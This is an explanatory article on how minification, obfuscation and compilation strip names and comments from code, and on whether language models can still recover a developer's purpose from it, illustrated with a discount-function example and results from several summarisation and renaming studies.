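# Whether language models can infer developer intent from minified or obfuscated code

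## What minification and obfuscation remove from code

Minification and obfuscation rewrite a program so that it runs as before but is harder to read. Minification removes comments and spacing and replaces local names with one or two letters, mainly so that web pages load faster. Obfuscation makes code hard to understand on purpose, either to protect a company's methods from copying or to hide malicious behaviour from a scanner. Compilation, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, also makes a program harder to read, though that isn't its purpose. A computer can run the program without the original names and comments, but people need them because they hold most of the plain-language evidence of what the developer was trying to achieve.

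Large language models can often explain code even after it has been minified or obfuscated. It is less clear how much of the developer's intent those explanations recover, and whether a model infers that intent from the code itself or recognises something from its training data. Any experiment on this question depends on knowing exactly what the transformation removed and what it kept.

JavaScript, the language that web browsers run, is usually minified. In a July 2025 crawl by the HTTP Archive (2025), which surveys the web every month, 62% of desktop and 63% of mobile home pages passed the minification test in Lighthouse, Google's automated page checker, up from 58% and 57% a year earlier. Deliberate obfuscation was far rarer when Skolka, Staicu and Pradel (2019), in *Anything to Hide?*, ran a classifier over 967,149 scripts from the 100,000 most popular websites. It labelled fewer than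 1% of them as obfuscated.

### One function before and after

A shop's website might contain this function:

```js
// rate is a fraction: 0.25 means 25% off
function priceAfterDiscount(price, rate) {
  return price * (1 - rate);
}
```

After minification it could look like this:

```js
function a(b,c){return b*(1-c)}
```

The comment, the layout and all three names have gone. The arithmetic has not changed, and neither has the number 1.

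Real minifiers often remove less than this. In an example from the documentation for Terser, an open-source JavaScript minifier, `add(first, second)` becomes `add(n,d)`. The function keeps its name because code in another file might call it. Terser shortens such top-level names only if the developer switches that on or declares the file to be a self-contained module. By default, it also leaves property names (the labels of fields inside an object) alone. The documentation warns in capitals that renaming them will break code, since programs often look properties up using text that Terser doesn't treat as a name. A call to the discount function may therefore well survive as `a(t.price,t.discountRate)`, and a reader who finds that line can tell what the function does. Terser also keeps text in quotation marks, calls to the browser and outside libraries, and comments that contain a licence notice.

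Minification also removes less obvious clues to intent, such as written-out calculations and function boundaries. Terser evaluates constant expressions in advance, so `add(1 + 2, 3 + 4)` becomes `add(3,7)`. In the same way, `7 * 24 * 60`, which a reader would recognize as the number of minutes in a week, becomes `10080`. If top-level changes are allowed, Terser also replaces the call to `add` with the function's contents and removes the function the developer had chosen to name. *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild* (Moog, Demmel and colleagues) classifies this kind of restructuring as advanced minification, while simple minification only deletes spaces and shortens names.

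Developers don't have to lose this information permanently. Terser can generate a source map, a separate file that links each piece of the minified code to its place in the original and can include the original text. Anyone with a map that includes this text can read the source, so the interesting case for research is a reader without one.

### Why the program still works

A JavaScript engine uses an identifier, the name a programmer chose for a variable, function, class or field, only to find the declaration it belongs to. If a minifier replaces `price` with `b` in the declaration and at every use, each use still refers to the same value. Programmers call this alpha-renaming. It works only if the new name doesn't collide with another name in the same scope. If both parameters of the discount function became `b`, the body would read `b*(1-b)` and compute something else.

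Renaming can break programs that inspect their own names while running, which JavaScript allows. Skolka and colleagues put ten popular libraries through a range of minifiers and obfuscators, then ran each library's own tests. About 70% of the minified versions passed every test, but fewer than half of the obfuscated ones did. Some failures came from bugs in the tools, and others from code that checked the name of a constructor (a function that builds objects) after the tool had shortened it. The tools may have improved in the seven years since, but experimenters still have good reason to run transformed code instead of assuming it is equivalent to the original. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) paired its renaming tool with checks of this kind.

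### How much each transformation hides

Ordinary minification hides the least. Obfuscation by renaming hides more because it also replaces names of classes, methods and fields that a minifier would keep. Le and colleagues used four renaming schemes: neutral placeholders such as `class1` and `var2`, strings of near-identical characters, words from an unrelated field such as medicine, and names that suggest the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. (They call only the placeholder scheme alpha-renaming, though all four replace names consistently.) Misleading names add false information, which placeholders don't, so a model may respond to the two differently. Names from outside libraries generally remain, as *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) notes of the Java obfuscators it studied.

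String encryption removes the readable text in quotation marks. If the discount function also rejected bad input with the message "Discount rate must be below 1", that message would be the best clue left in the code after renaming. JavaScript Obfuscator, an open-source tool, moves such text into an encoded list and decodes it only while the program runs. A cruder method is to split the text. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, shows how a script can assemble "https://" from three fragments so that a search for web addresses finds nothing.

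Control-flow flattening attacks the order of the steps. The tool cuts the program into blocks and runs them through a central dispatcher, typically a loop around a `switch` statement, with a variable that selects the next block. Applied to the discount function, it might give this:

```js
function a(b,c){
  let d=2,e;
  while(true){
    switch(d){
      case 0: return b*e;
      case 1: e=b+c; d=2; break;
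      case 2: e=1-c; d=0; break;
    }
  }
}
```

The result is still the price times one minus the rate, but a reader has to trace the value of `d` to see this and to discover that the block labelled 1 never runs. Obfuscators often add dead code like this as a separate technique. Reformatting tools can restore the indentation of such a program but, as Cisco Talos points out, they cannot recover the original names or turn the dispatcher back into normal logic.

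Compiling to machine code and then stripping the result usually removes the most. Compilation discards local variable names and most type information. Function names can remain in a table inside the file, but stripping removes it. A decompiler can turn the stripped binary back into approximate source code, but it has to make up placeholder names. Text strings and the names of system functions often survive stripping. Compiling Java removes less, because the compiled files keep class, method and field names unless developers rename them to hide them.

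This order is a rough guide to how much a reader loses, but it doesn't exactly match how hard each step is for a model to undo. In *JsDeObsBench*, Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) asked GPT-4o and five small open-weight models, all from 2023 or 2024, to rewrite obfuscated JavaScript in readable form. The removal of spaces and comments was the easiest transformation to reverse, and string obfuscation was the hardest, harder than flattening. Queyrut and colleagues found the opposite for Java with open-weight models from 2025 and 2026: control-flow obfuscation hurt the recovery of names more than string encryption did. The tasks differ enough to explain some of this. Chen and colleagues required a whole program that still ran, and string obfuscation produced their longest inputs, about 2,430 characters on average against 470 for compacted code, so length may account for part of the difficulty. Their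 programs were also solutions to coding puzzles, which probably contain few revealing messages even before obfuscation.

### Four things that "intent" can mean

Le and colleagues describe code as having two channels: structure, which determines what a program does, and names, which convey intent. This distinction is a useful start, but "intent" covers several things that don't always go together, and the discount function is enough to distinguish them.

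The function's behaviour is what it does when it runs. Given 80 and 0.25, it returns 60, and so does the minified version. Its intended behaviour is what the developer meant it to do, which matches its actual behaviour only if there is no bug. If the developer had typed a plus sign by mistake, the function would return 100, but the intended answer would still be 60. The original name would make the mistake obvious, but the minified version of the faulty function, `b*(1+c)`, looks like a correct way to add sales tax.

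Purpose is the task in the world that the code serves, here taking a discount off a price. The same formula gives the light that passes through a filter or the pay left after a deduction, so neither people nor models can determine the purpose from the arithmetic alone. Rationale is why the developer wrote the code this way. The rate may be a fraction because the supplier's data arrives in that form, or the function may do no rounding because the payment service rounds the total later and an earlier version that rounded each item was off by a cent. If a comment recorded the reason, minification deleted it. More often, probably nobody wrote the reason in the code, so even the original does not contain it.

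Le and colleagues mostly use "intent" to mean purpose. A model can recover a function's purpose without recovering its rationale, and it can describe the function's behaviour line by line without identifying its purpose.

### How researchers measure recovery

Researchers cannot directly observe what a developer meant, so they score stand-ins for it. The most natural one is a written summary of the code, which tests purpose together with some behaviour. Because good summaries differ in wording, a language model often grades them. In the study by Le and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated each summary from 1 to 5 on qualities such as capture of intent and faithfulness to the code, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. In a worked example given to the judge, "Converts JSON text into a dict object" earns full marks against a reference that expresses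 the same idea in other words. A score of 70 is an average grade and does not mean that 70% of the summaries were right. The judge can also make mistakes or be biased, and GPT-4o was itself one of the four models under test.

Scoring is trivial if the model picks the correct description of the code from, say, four options. But random guessing would score about 25%, and the options themselves give hints. Someone who would never have thought of discounts on seeing `b*(1-c)` may still pick "reduces a price by a percentage" over "sorts a list".

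In identifier recovery, a model proposes meaningful names for identifiers whose original names have been removed. The strictest measure is exact match, which gives credit only for the original spelling. Queyrut and colleagues describe a Java method in which Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from April 2025, proposed `getResource` and `logger` where the developer had written `getURL` and `log`. Exact match counts both as failures, although they are sensible names.

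Measures with partial credit soften this. Token F1 splits each name into words and combines two shares: precision, the share of the proposed words that appear in the original, and recall, the share of the original's words that appear in the proposal. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For `getResource` against `getURL`, both shares are one half, so the F1 is also one half. For `logger` against `log`, it is zero because the words differ, although a measure based on letters would give one half. F1 can also give a wrong answer more credit than a reasonable one. The reasonable suggestion `applyDiscount` has an F1 of 0.4 against `priceAfterDiscount`, while `priceBeforeDiscount`, which means the opposite, reaches 0.67. Queyrut and colleagues therefore add BERTScore, which uses a language model to turn each word fragment into a list of numbers and compares those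 lists, so that synonyms and other related words can count as close. But opposites often appear in similar sentences, so relying on BERTScore to distinguish "before" from "after" would be risky.

In output prediction, the model receives a program and an input and must give the result. The task measures only behaviour, so it is a useful control. Consistent renaming should not affect the score if the model really follows the code. The usual score is Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct. Le and colleagues ran each problem five times to estimate both. If two of the five runs succeed, Pass@1 is 0.4 but Pass@3 is 0.9, because only one of the ten possible sets of three runs contains no success. The two scores are therefore not comparable, and a model can have a high Pass@3 while being rather unreliable.

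A test written by the model comes closest to intended behaviour because it includes a test oracle, the part that specifies the correct result. Suppose a model receives the discount function with the mistaken plus sign. If its test expects 60 for a price of 80 and a rate of 0.25, the model has recovered what the developer meant. If the test expects 100, the model has copied the bug, and the test will pass until the bug is fixed.

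## What code can and cannot reveal about intent in principle

The meaning of the names in the discount function doesn't affect how a browser runs it, but a programmer reads the names first and often needs little else. Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020) build on this difference in *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints*. They argue that code combines an algorithmic channel, which specifies what the machine does, with a natural-language channel of identifiers and comments, which explains the purpose and context to people. Reading a function name such as `quicksort` is much quicker than stepping through the algorithm, provided the name is correct.

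### Two ways of reading a program

For a given compiler and platform, a machine can interpret a program in only one way, and Casalnuovo and colleagues assign that interpretation a probability of 1. People rarely work through every statement. They guess the meaning from clues, so their reading is better described by a probability distribution, p(m′ | l), where l is the program text and m′ is a meaning the reader might infer. The developer's intended meaning is very probable when the code is clear and less probable when it is eccentric.

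In the theory of Casalnuovo and colleagues, both channels of code, the operations and the names, contain clues for human readers. The operations contain them because developers tend to write a given computation in a few familiar ways. Most would write `i+1` rather than `1+i`, for example, though the machine treats them alike. A reader who knows such habits can learn something about intent, as well as behaviour, from the operations alone.

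There is good evidence that code is this regular. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) trained simple statistical models to predict the next token (a word or symbol) from the few before it. They measured the models' uncertainty in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely options. For English, uncertainty levelled off just under 8 bits, roughly a choice among 250 words. For ten Java projects, it was typically 3 to 4 bits, or 8 to 16 options. A model trained on one Java project also predicted the rest of that project better than it predicted the other nine. Similarly, models predicted C programs better when trained on programs from the same field, such as web or graphics software.

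Hindle and colleagues removed comments before the test but kept identifiers, so some of this regularity must lie in names that a minifier would delete. But Casalnuovo and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, preferences among equivalent expressions persisted when the names were hidden, so names don't account for all of it. Hindle and colleagues also proposed treating code summarisation as translation, with a model learning from code paired with comments or with the messages developers write when they save a change. Such a model would learn which descriptions usually go with which code, but would have no other access to what a particular developer meant.

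### Naur's objection

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) doubted that a program, even a complete and well-documented one, contains everything its developers know. He argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

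His main example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. Group A wrote it, and group B set out to extend it for another computer. Group B had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and access to group A's advice. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the compiler and would have ruined its structure. Group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Later programmers worked on the compiler without group A. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

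Naur lists three things that programmers know beyond what their documents record. They can explain which part of the world each piece of the program corresponds to, which is close to purpose. They can explain why each piece is as it is, which is rationale. They also know how to change the program well. Many edits may correctly produce the same new behaviour, but only some fit the design. Naur concludes that nobody can re-establish a program's theory from its documentation alone.

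The compiler story may show only that group B failed to use what was written, since the documents described the neglected facilities at length. It doesn't prove that writing can never convey a program's theory. Naur's deeper reason is that a theory depends on seeing similarities between real situations, which no list of rules can capture. That is a fair objection to rulebooks but a weaker one to language models, which don't work from such a list. Naur also allows that newcomers may build a theory of an old program, though it may differ from the original. That warning is more useful here, because a reader can find an explanation that fits all the code and still not know whether the developers would recognise it.

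Two recent papers reject Naur's conclusion. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, argues that coding agents retain nothing between sessions, so a program's theory has to be stored outside them, mainly in the code. But the agents' need for the theory doesn't establish that the code contains it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) defends well-written prose as a highly effective way to convey a theory. Neither argument helps much with minified code. Monperrus concedes that goals, values and the reasons for a choice cannot be executed, and that code carries them in comments, identifiers and documentation. For example, minification would delete a comment explaining why a safety margin is set to a certain number but keep the number itself.

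### Many sources, one result

Naur's argument concerns what developers fail to write down. But even when they write everything down, renaming and compiling turn many different sources into the same result, as with `b*(1-c)`. No procedure can recover the original source from that result alone, because the details that distinguished it from the other sources are gone. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

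*The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster, 1993) gives the example of code that finds a seat on a flight, checks that it is available and reserves it for a customer. With the names replaced, the code might read `if((a=b(c))&&d(a))e(a,f)`, which could just as well reserve a hotel room or a library book. The paper argues that arithmetic and data handling have no built-in connection to airline seats, so no algorithm can make that connection with complete confidence. People make it through what the paper calls plausible reasoning, adding up clues until one explanation seems good enough.

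Compilers can turn distinct functions into identical machine code even when no one is trying to hide what the functions do. Coutant, Taylor and Demetriou (2010) found in *Safe ICF* that large C++ programs tend to contain many functions with identical machine code, and that merging them could in theory remove as much as 10% of the code. Some of these duplicates probably come from a single template that the compiler copied for several data types, so the 10% figure doesn't measure how much code with different purposes ends up identical.

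Code may retain little evidence of its developer's intent after it is compiled, stripped and decompiled. *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a function originally named `rtp_sess_ssrc`, which returns the number that identifies the source of a media stream. In the decompiled version, the function is called `FUN_00100d30`. It returns zero if its input is zero, and otherwise reads a number stored four bytes beyond the address it receives. Many functions that fetch a field from a record do the same.

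### Inference from likelihoods

If the code doesn't settle the purpose, a reader can still ask which purpose is most probable. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the evidence:

P(purpose | code, context) ∝ P(purpose) × P(code | purpose) × P(context | code, purpose)

The left side is the probability of a purpose given the code and its surroundings. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the reader multiplies the three terms for each candidate purpose, then scales the results to add up to 1. P(purpose) is the prior, or how common the purpose is before any evidence. P(code | purpose) is how likely a developer with that purpose would be to produce this code, and the last term is the corresponding probability for the surrounding context.

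Suppose `b*(1-c)` could only be calculating a discount (prior probability 0.5), a tax deduction (0.3) or depreciation, the loss of an asset's value over time (0.2). The code fits all three equally, so it leaves these probabilities unchanged. Then the reader notices the string "VAT" (value added tax) nearby.

| Purpose | Prior | Chance of "VAT" nearby | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
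| Discount | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| Tax deduction | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.94 |
| Depreciation | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

One short string makes the second choice nearly certain, but that result depends on the estimates. Online shops often handle discounts and VAT in the same file, so 0.02 may be far too low. If it were 0.3, the probability of a tax deduction would fall to 0.54 and that of a discount would rise to 0.45.

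Real code also would not fit the three purposes equally well. If developers usually wrote discounts as `price - price * rate` and depreciation as `value * (1 - rate)`, the second form would be weak evidence for depreciation. The habits described by Casalnuovo and colleagues enter the formula in this way. Tools that rewrite expressions can erase such evidence even when they preserve the code's behaviour.

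In the example, the best possible guess without the string is "discount", which is right half the time. A more capable model may estimate the priors and likelihoods better and notice clues that a weaker one misses, but on functions like this it cannot be right more than half the time on average unless it gets more evidence or remembers the original file from training.

### A bug that only a name reveals

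The formula also shows how much a name matters when the developer of the discount function has typed a plus sign by mistake. Suppose, as another invented example, that discounts and surcharges are equally common and that developers get the sign wrong once in 100 times. A reader who sees only `b*(1+c)` should then conclude with 99% confidence that the function adds a surcharge as intended, and will be wrong in exactly the cases where the plus sign is a bug.

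Now suppose the word "discount" survives in the function's name. If half of discount functions have the word in their names but only one surcharge function in 10,000 does, the probability that the function was meant to apply a discount rises from 1% to about 98%, so the plus sign now looks like a mistake.

Casalnuovo and colleagues regard such mismatches between channels as strong signs of confusing or faulty code. In a security example from the Imperial College London seminar abstract *Dual Channel Software Engineering*, a program prints a variable called `secret`, which should at least prompt someone to investigate. The operation is legal, and only the name makes it suspicious. But a mismatch doesn't show which channel is wrong. Someone may have turned the discount function into a surcharge and forgotten to rename it.

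The string "VAT" near `b*(1-c)` would suggest that the code is meant to remove VAT from a total, but also that it may be wrong. Removing 20% VAT from a total of 120 means dividing by 1.2, which gives 100, while `b*(1-c)` with a rate of 0.2 gives 96. The formula is correct only if `c` is the tax as a share of the total.

Even a good name may not settle the intended behaviour. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every repeated number. Either could be a bug, depending on what the user wanted, and Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say which result is correct.

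### How much code can narrow the choice

Code without meaningful names can still reveal its purpose. Biggerstaff and colleagues exempt sorting, searching and numerical integration from their argument, because a reader can recognise these almost entirely from the pattern of operations. Some everyday tasks are nearly as distinctive. Suppose a function doubles every second digit of a number, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, adds everything up and checks whether the total is divisible by 10. It is almost certainly running the Luhn check, which catches mistyped card numbers. Mobile phone serial numbers use the same check, so a little doubt about the purpose remains.

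Code therefore underdetermines its purpose to varying degrees, and a one-line formula is close to the worst case. Longer programs offer more clues. If five independent clues each favour one purpose by three to one, together they favour it by 243 to one, though real clues overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Biggerstaff and colleagues list several clues besides names, including which definitions sit together and how programs in a field are usually organised. Once a reader has identified a table of running processes, the scheduler that uses it becomes easier to recognise.

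Recognising an algorithm doesn't necessarily reveal its purpose, because the same sort can rank search results or overdue debts. The developer's reasons for choosing it are even harder to infer, because rejected alternatives usually leave no trace in the operations.

### What the experiments should show

If this account is right, removing names should damage summaries of purpose more than descriptions of behaviour, and should do more damage for business code than for solutions to programming contests, which often use well-known algorithms. Le and colleagues point out that output prediction should hardly suffer. If it did, that would mean the model had been relying on names or memory for something it could have worked out, because the code still contains the information about its behaviour.

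Misleading names need a more careful test because a false name is still evidence, so even an ideal reader might guess the wrong purpose. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), which puts names in conflict with program structure, accepts that neither people nor models should be expected to ignore names. Letting a name override behaviour that the code fully determines is a clearer failure than guessing the wrong purpose.

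Models that restore names in minified JavaScript should do well where a variable's use leaves few plausible names, as with a loop counter, and badly where a name records a fact about the business. Compiled programs should be harder still, with much of the evidence coming from surviving strings and calls to system functions. Surrounding context should help when it favours one candidate purpose over the others, as "VAT" did, but code that fits all of them equally should add little. Renaming should hurt the performance of a coding agent that can search a whole repository and run its tests less than that of a model that sees one function. If the agent's performance drops sharply while plenty of evidence remains, memorisation becomes a plausible explanation.

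Tests written from faulty code will probably often treat the bug as correct behavior unless a name, comment or specification suggests otherwise. Developers' reasons for design choices are probably found mainly in records outside the code, such as discussions of a change. Without such a record, a model may still offer a fluent reason for a choice, but there would be little reason to believe it was the developer's.

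## Experiments that remove names and ask for a summary

The simplest way to test these predictions is to ask a model to summarise the same code with and without its names. Le and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, from May 2024, and three open-weight models released between March and July 2025: DeepSeek V3 (the March version), Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder 480B.

The code came from ClassEval, a collection of Python classes, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of solutions to programming-contest problems. A class bundles data with the functions that work on it, called methods. For ClassEval, the models summarised each class as a whole and each of its methods. GPT-4o then marked every summary against a reference description. The table gives the average scores out of 100 before and after renaming, with the change in brackets.

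| Model | ClassEval, whole class | ClassEval, single methods | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 58.7 (−28.6) | 65.9 → 44.6 (−21.3) | 73.4 → 70.1 (−3.3) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 → 72.1 (−15.1) | 55.9 → 49.6 (−6.3) | 87.7 → 82.1 (−5.6) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 → 76.7 (−11.0) | 56.2 → 51.9 (−4.3) | 83.6 → 78.4 (−5.2) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 → 66.4 (−19.8) | 56.0 → 48.1 (−7.9) | 77.5 → 78.2 (+0.7) |
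| Average change | −18.6 | −10.0 | −3.4 |

In their text, Le and colleagues report an average drop of under three points on LiveCodeBench and a score of 80.2 for Llama 4 Maverick after renaming. Their table of results doesn't support either figure, so the numbers here follow the table.

On whole classes, the four models scored almost the same when the code had names, but were up to 18 points apart when the names were removed, and GPT-4o, the oldest, scored lowest. The judge used a five-point scale, so one mark is worth 20 or 25 points, depending on how the researchers converted it. GPT-4o therefore lost between 1.1 and 1.4 marks, which is roughly the difference on the judge's scale between a summary that misses a minor detail and one that captures only part of the intent.

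One of the classes runs the game Minesweeper. When the code contained names such as `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, GPT-4o identified the game and explained its setup, play and winning condition. After renaming, it described the code line by line, including updates to a grid and additions to neighbouring cells, but never named the game. Unlike `b*(1-c)`, which fits several purposes equally well, the renamed code still contained a decisive clue to its purpose. Each number on a Minesweeper board counts the mines in the neighbouring cells, and few other programs work that way. GPT-4o described the additions that produce these counts but either didn't recognise the game or didn't mention it.

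### What a lower score means

It is hard to tell which of the two happened, because the prompt asked for a summary of the class and its methods without asking what the code was for or inviting a guess. A line-by-line account reasonably answers that request, and a cautious model might give one rather than risk a wrong guess. Some of the drop may therefore reflect how the models chose to answer.

The marking also penalised summaries that were accurate but literal. Whoever wrote the reference for the Minesweeper class presumably knew what the game was. An accurate summary of the minified discount function, "multiplies the first number by one minus the second", would probably get two or three out of five when marked against "returns the price after a discount", so even a perfect reader would lose marks on code like this. The wrong guess "takes tax off a price" might score the same. A low score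 can therefore mean either that the model misread the code or that it described the behaviour correctly but left out the purpose.

Separate ratings for intent and faithfulness would have helped distinguish these cases. Le and colleagues say the judge gave both ratings, but in their published prompt they ask for only one overall rating.

GPT-4o also marked its own summaries. If it favoured them, that might explain some of its ten-point lead on methods with their original names. It can't easily explain the drop, since GPT-4o gave itself the lowest scores of the four on renamed classes and methods. *Agent4cs* (Tang, Sarikayak and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier research in which even the best model judge often misjudged code summaries. But random errors would not produce a large drop on ClassEval and a small one on LiveCodeBench, so renaming probably did make the class summaries worse, though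 the size of the effect is much less certain.

### Contest solutions and student exercises

One of the LiveCodeBench functions turns text into a palindrome. It compares the letters at equal distances from the two ends and replaces both with whichever comes first in the alphabet. With or without the original names, the models summarized it as making a palindrome through symmetrical changes. They left out the rule about which letter to keep, even when the name `makeSmallestPalindrome` was there as a clue.

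Le and colleagues suggest two reasons why models can still summarise contest code after renaming. The code's structure often reveals the task, and its original variable names contain little information. The median length of a variable name is about two characters in LiveCodeBench and eight in ClassEval. Memorisation is a third possibility, because solutions to contest problems circulate widely online and a model might recognise one even with new names. The summary scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

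Accuracy fell further in a larger experiment on contest code, though mainly for small models. *The Code Barrier* (Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and eleven open-weight models on solutions to 250 Java problems. The open-weight models dated from 2023 to early 2025 and had roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A description counted as accurate if two model judges both rated its similarity to the reference at 0.5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Renaming variables reduced the share of accurate descriptions by 18.6 percentage points on average, but by only 7.3 points for GPT-4o. Adding dead code reduced it by 6.2 points on average. Encrypting numbers and text reduced it by 21.4 points on average and by 19.9 points for GPT-4o.

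Removing comments made little difference. On 101 programs with English comments, GPT-4o's accuracy was about 87% with them and 84% without, and the differences across the models were not statistically significant.

The obfuscation results are less reliable than they look because the procedure changed along with the code. Each model described the plain programs itself. For the obfuscated programs, according to the paper's methods section, each model first rewrote the code in readable form, and GPT-4o then described the rewritten version. One of the two judges also changed. A model could therefore lose points by damaging a program while rewriting it, or gain them because GPT-4o was better at describing code. Some of the small models could barely do the task. More than half of StarChat's descriptions, even of plain code, had nothing to do with programming. GPT-4o's 7.3-point loss is easier to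 interpret because GPT-4o wrote the descriptions in both conditions, although only the renamed code went through the extra rewriting step.

*The Code Barrier* also tests something narrower than whether models can infer purpose. Contest problems often include a story that no model could infer from the code, such as the paper's example of Batman sorting criminals by threat level. Nikiema and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the problem statements without their stories, then corrected 27 of them by hand. This made the test fairer, but the rewritten statements mostly describe what the code does. GPT-4o's modest loss is thus consistent with its small drop on LiveCodeBench, where a model can also get most of what it needs for a good summary from the code.

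Removing names had almost no effect in an experiment with student programs. In *Generating Planning Feedback for Open-Ended Programming Exercises with LLMs*, Demirtaş, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wanted to give beginners feedback on how they had approached a problem. They asked GPT-4o to label each short Python program with any of nine common patterns it contained, such as counting items or checking whether a number is even. The prompt defined each pattern and gave three examples.

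The researchers then replaced the students' variable and function names with placeholders. They scored the labels with micro-F1, which applies the F1 formula to all the labels together. GPT-4o's score went from 0.837 to 0.842 on programs that passed every test, and from 0.760 to 0.754 on those that passed only some. On the fully correct programs, the score of an older method based on CodeBERT, a small code model from 2020, fell from 0.650 to 0.530. The names therefore contained useful clues, but GPT-4o scored about as well without them.

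This is good evidence that GPT-4o could recognise familiar structures without names, at least when it had a list to choose from. But a label such as "counting" doesn't reveal the code's purpose, since it is correct whether a loop counts votes or parcels. The researchers assigned the correct labels by reading the programs, so the answers were largely visible in the code. GPT-4o could do well on this task and still fail to identify Minesweeper, because the class summary required it to supply the purpose itself.

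### Neutral placeholders on their own

The renamed scores in the table from Le and colleagues combine results for neutral placeholders and misleading names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, test the two separately with a framework called Face/Off, which produces several versions of each program: one with similar names, one with placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` (the Anonymous condition), and one with misleading names from an unrelated program. Face/Off renames only identifiers that the supplied code defines, and the researchers checked that renaming left the rest of the program's structure unchanged.

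The paper appeared in September 2026 but tested only models from July 2024 or earlier. The table shows how neutral placeholders affected the four general-purpose and coding models that answered prompts.

| Model | Matching, accuracy | Summarisation, ROUGE-L | Completion, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 → 67.6 | 18.8 → 15.0 | 66.9 → 65.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0 → 87.6 | 17.8 → 15.3 | 62.2 → 58.3 |
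| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 → 85.3 | 19.9 → 15.9 | 86.2 → 89.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.3 → 79.7 | 17.8 → 14.4 | 88.2 → 83.9 |

Shen and colleagues also give a second figure, about 71.5, for GPT-3.5-turbo's matching score with placeholders. Their main results list the same score for similar names, so one of the figures may be under the wrong heading. Depending on which figure is right, placeholders lower the model's score by about 7 or 11 points.

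In the matching task, the models judged whether a description fitted a piece of code. They almost never accepted a wrong description, with or without names, so nearly all their errors were rejections of correct ones. GPT-4o mini accepted 77% of the correct descriptions with names but only 59% without them. Yet when the models had to choose between the correct description and a wrong one, replacing names with placeholders made almost no difference for three of the four. The code still contained enough evidence to show which description was better, but often not enough for a model to accept that description on its own. Some of these rejections may have been justified, since a description can include facts that only the original names revealed.

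Code search gave a similar result. The researchers used models that convert text and code into lists of numbers, then ranked programs by how closely they matched a query. Each search scored 1 if the right program came first, one half if second, one third if third, and so on. When placeholders replaced names, the average score, multiplied by 100, fell from 91 to 72 for OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 and from 93 to 73 for CodeBERT. It fell less, from 94 to 80, for GraphCodeBERT, a related model whose training included how values move through a program. Training on structure seems to have made GraphCodeBERT somewhat less dependent on names.

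Code completion changed least. The model saw a function's first line and the start of its body, without a description of the problem, and had to write the rest. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 even did slightly better with placeholders. The tests checked only behaviour, and the visible lines still contained much of the evidence the model needed.

### When the score rewards copying

The summarisation scores in Face/Off warrant more caution, because a summary can contain the right words and still describe the wrong behaviour. The paper uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that a summary shares with the reference in the same order, even if other words come between them. All four models lost between 14% and 20% of their original score.

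Shen and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words and symbols in the code, which destroyed the program but kept its names, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to summarise the result. It scored 15.0, the same as for intact code with placeholders instead of names. The researchers point out that a one-sentence summary may earn credit just for having the right topic.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, had already found one reason for this. In a standard collection of Python functions, the reference descriptions often repeat words from the function names, so a model can score well by copying them. The largest Llama 2 model, from 2023, scored 22.4 on BLEU, another measure of shared wording, when given the whole function. It still scored 18.2 when given only the first line, which contains the function's name and inputs.

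The name was useful but not essential. When Haldar and Hockenmaier scrambled only the function name, the same model scored 21.3. In one example, the function body still contained several YouTube addresses and a variable called `url`, which made it fairly easy to guess that the code extracts a video's identifier from a link.

Shen and colleagues changed one identifier at a time and found that function names had the largest average effect on summaries, although each appeared only about once in the code. Minifiers often keep the names of top-level functions, so ordinary minified code may be easier to summarise than these experiments suggest.

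### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the ClassEval summary test on a frontier model from 2026. The drops of 11 points for DeepSeek V3 and 29 points for GPT-4o are results for older models, and current ones may do much better.

Tang and colleagues used more realistic conditions. They gave seven models, including GPT-5 from August 2025, whole repositories with the original names and documentation removed, and three software developers rated the summaries of individual functions. But their main results compare a team of AI agents with simpler ways of prompting the same models, so they don't measure how much intent was lost with the names. Folder summaries also scored higher when they agreed with the summaries of the folders inside, which could all be wrong in the same way.

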